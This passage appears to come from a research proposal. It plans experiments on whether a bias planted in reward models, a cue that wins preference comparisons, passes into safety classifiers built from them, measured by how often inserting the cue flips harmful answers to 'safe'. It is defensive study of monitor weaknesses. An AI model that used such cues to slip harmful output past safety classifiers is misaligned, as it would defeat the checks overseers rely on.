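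All the classifiers would then train on the same safety labels, in the same order and with the same settings. Each would get a new output layer with identical starting weights. The researchers would repeat the training with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 labels, since existing guard models have used from about 10,000 to more than a million. In the main version, the cue would never appear in the safety examples. In a second version, it would appear equally often in harmful and harmless examples, which should teach the classifier to ignore it.

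Training each of the three reward models with five random seeds would produce 15 models. One classifier run from each of these, plus five from each of the other two starting points, would make 25 runs at each number of labels, or 75 for each cue. This is feasible with models of one to three billion parameters. The analysis should treat each reward-model seed as one observation, because classifiers built from the same reward model share its quirks.

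For the test, the researchers would insert either the cue or a control sentence into harmful answers that people have labelled, and count the verdicts that change to "safe". The 282 harmful answers in WildGuardTest are barely enough. If the true flip rates were 5% for the balanced group and 10% for the biased group, and the two sets of flips were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points. Detecting that difference 80% of the time would take about 430 answers. The researchers should also record the change in the log-odds of "unsafe", which uses information even from answers that don't flip. The test should also include harmless answers, because a cue that makes texts look safer should reduce false alarms too.

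### What the results would mean

The best evidence of transfer would be a higher flip rate in the biased group than in the balanced one, after subtracting the effect of the control sentence. The difference should grow with the strength of the planted bias and appear across most seeds. If transfer depends on how much evidence the safety labels contain, the difference should also shrink as labels are added or when they cover the cue. A further check would be to reverse the experiment so that the copy with the cue loses 95% of its comparisons, in which case the resulting classifier should treat the cue as a sign of harm.

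Similar flip rates in the two groups would count against transfer, provided the reward models had clearly learned the planted bias. The result would also need to be precise. An interval that excluded differences of more than two points would be informative, but one from −5 to +8 would be inconclusive. If a difference appeared with 1,000 labels and disappeared with 100,000, the bias would be able to transfer, but ordinary safety training would remove it.

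Other patterns would point to other causes:

- If even the classifier built from the pretrained model treated apologies as safe, pretraining or the safety labels would be enough to produce the bias.
- If the bias appeared in every group except the pretrained one, instruction tuning would be the likely source.
- If both reward models produced more sensitive classifiers than the instruction-tuned model did, training on preference pairs would increase sensitivity to the cue whichever way the labels leaned.
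- If the biased group reacted more strongly to the cue but in different directions for different seeds, preference training would have made the cue easier to detect without passing on its direction.

The researchers could use the same reward models to test two of the other routes. They could train a policy against each reward model and prompt each policy to act as a safety judge, using the same instruction and counterfactual pairs. They could also have each policy write the harmless examples for a new safety dataset, then train a classifier on each dataset, starting from the pretrained model. If the cue flipped more verdicts when the examples came from the biased group, the bias must have come from the examples, because the classifier's backbone would have had no preference training.
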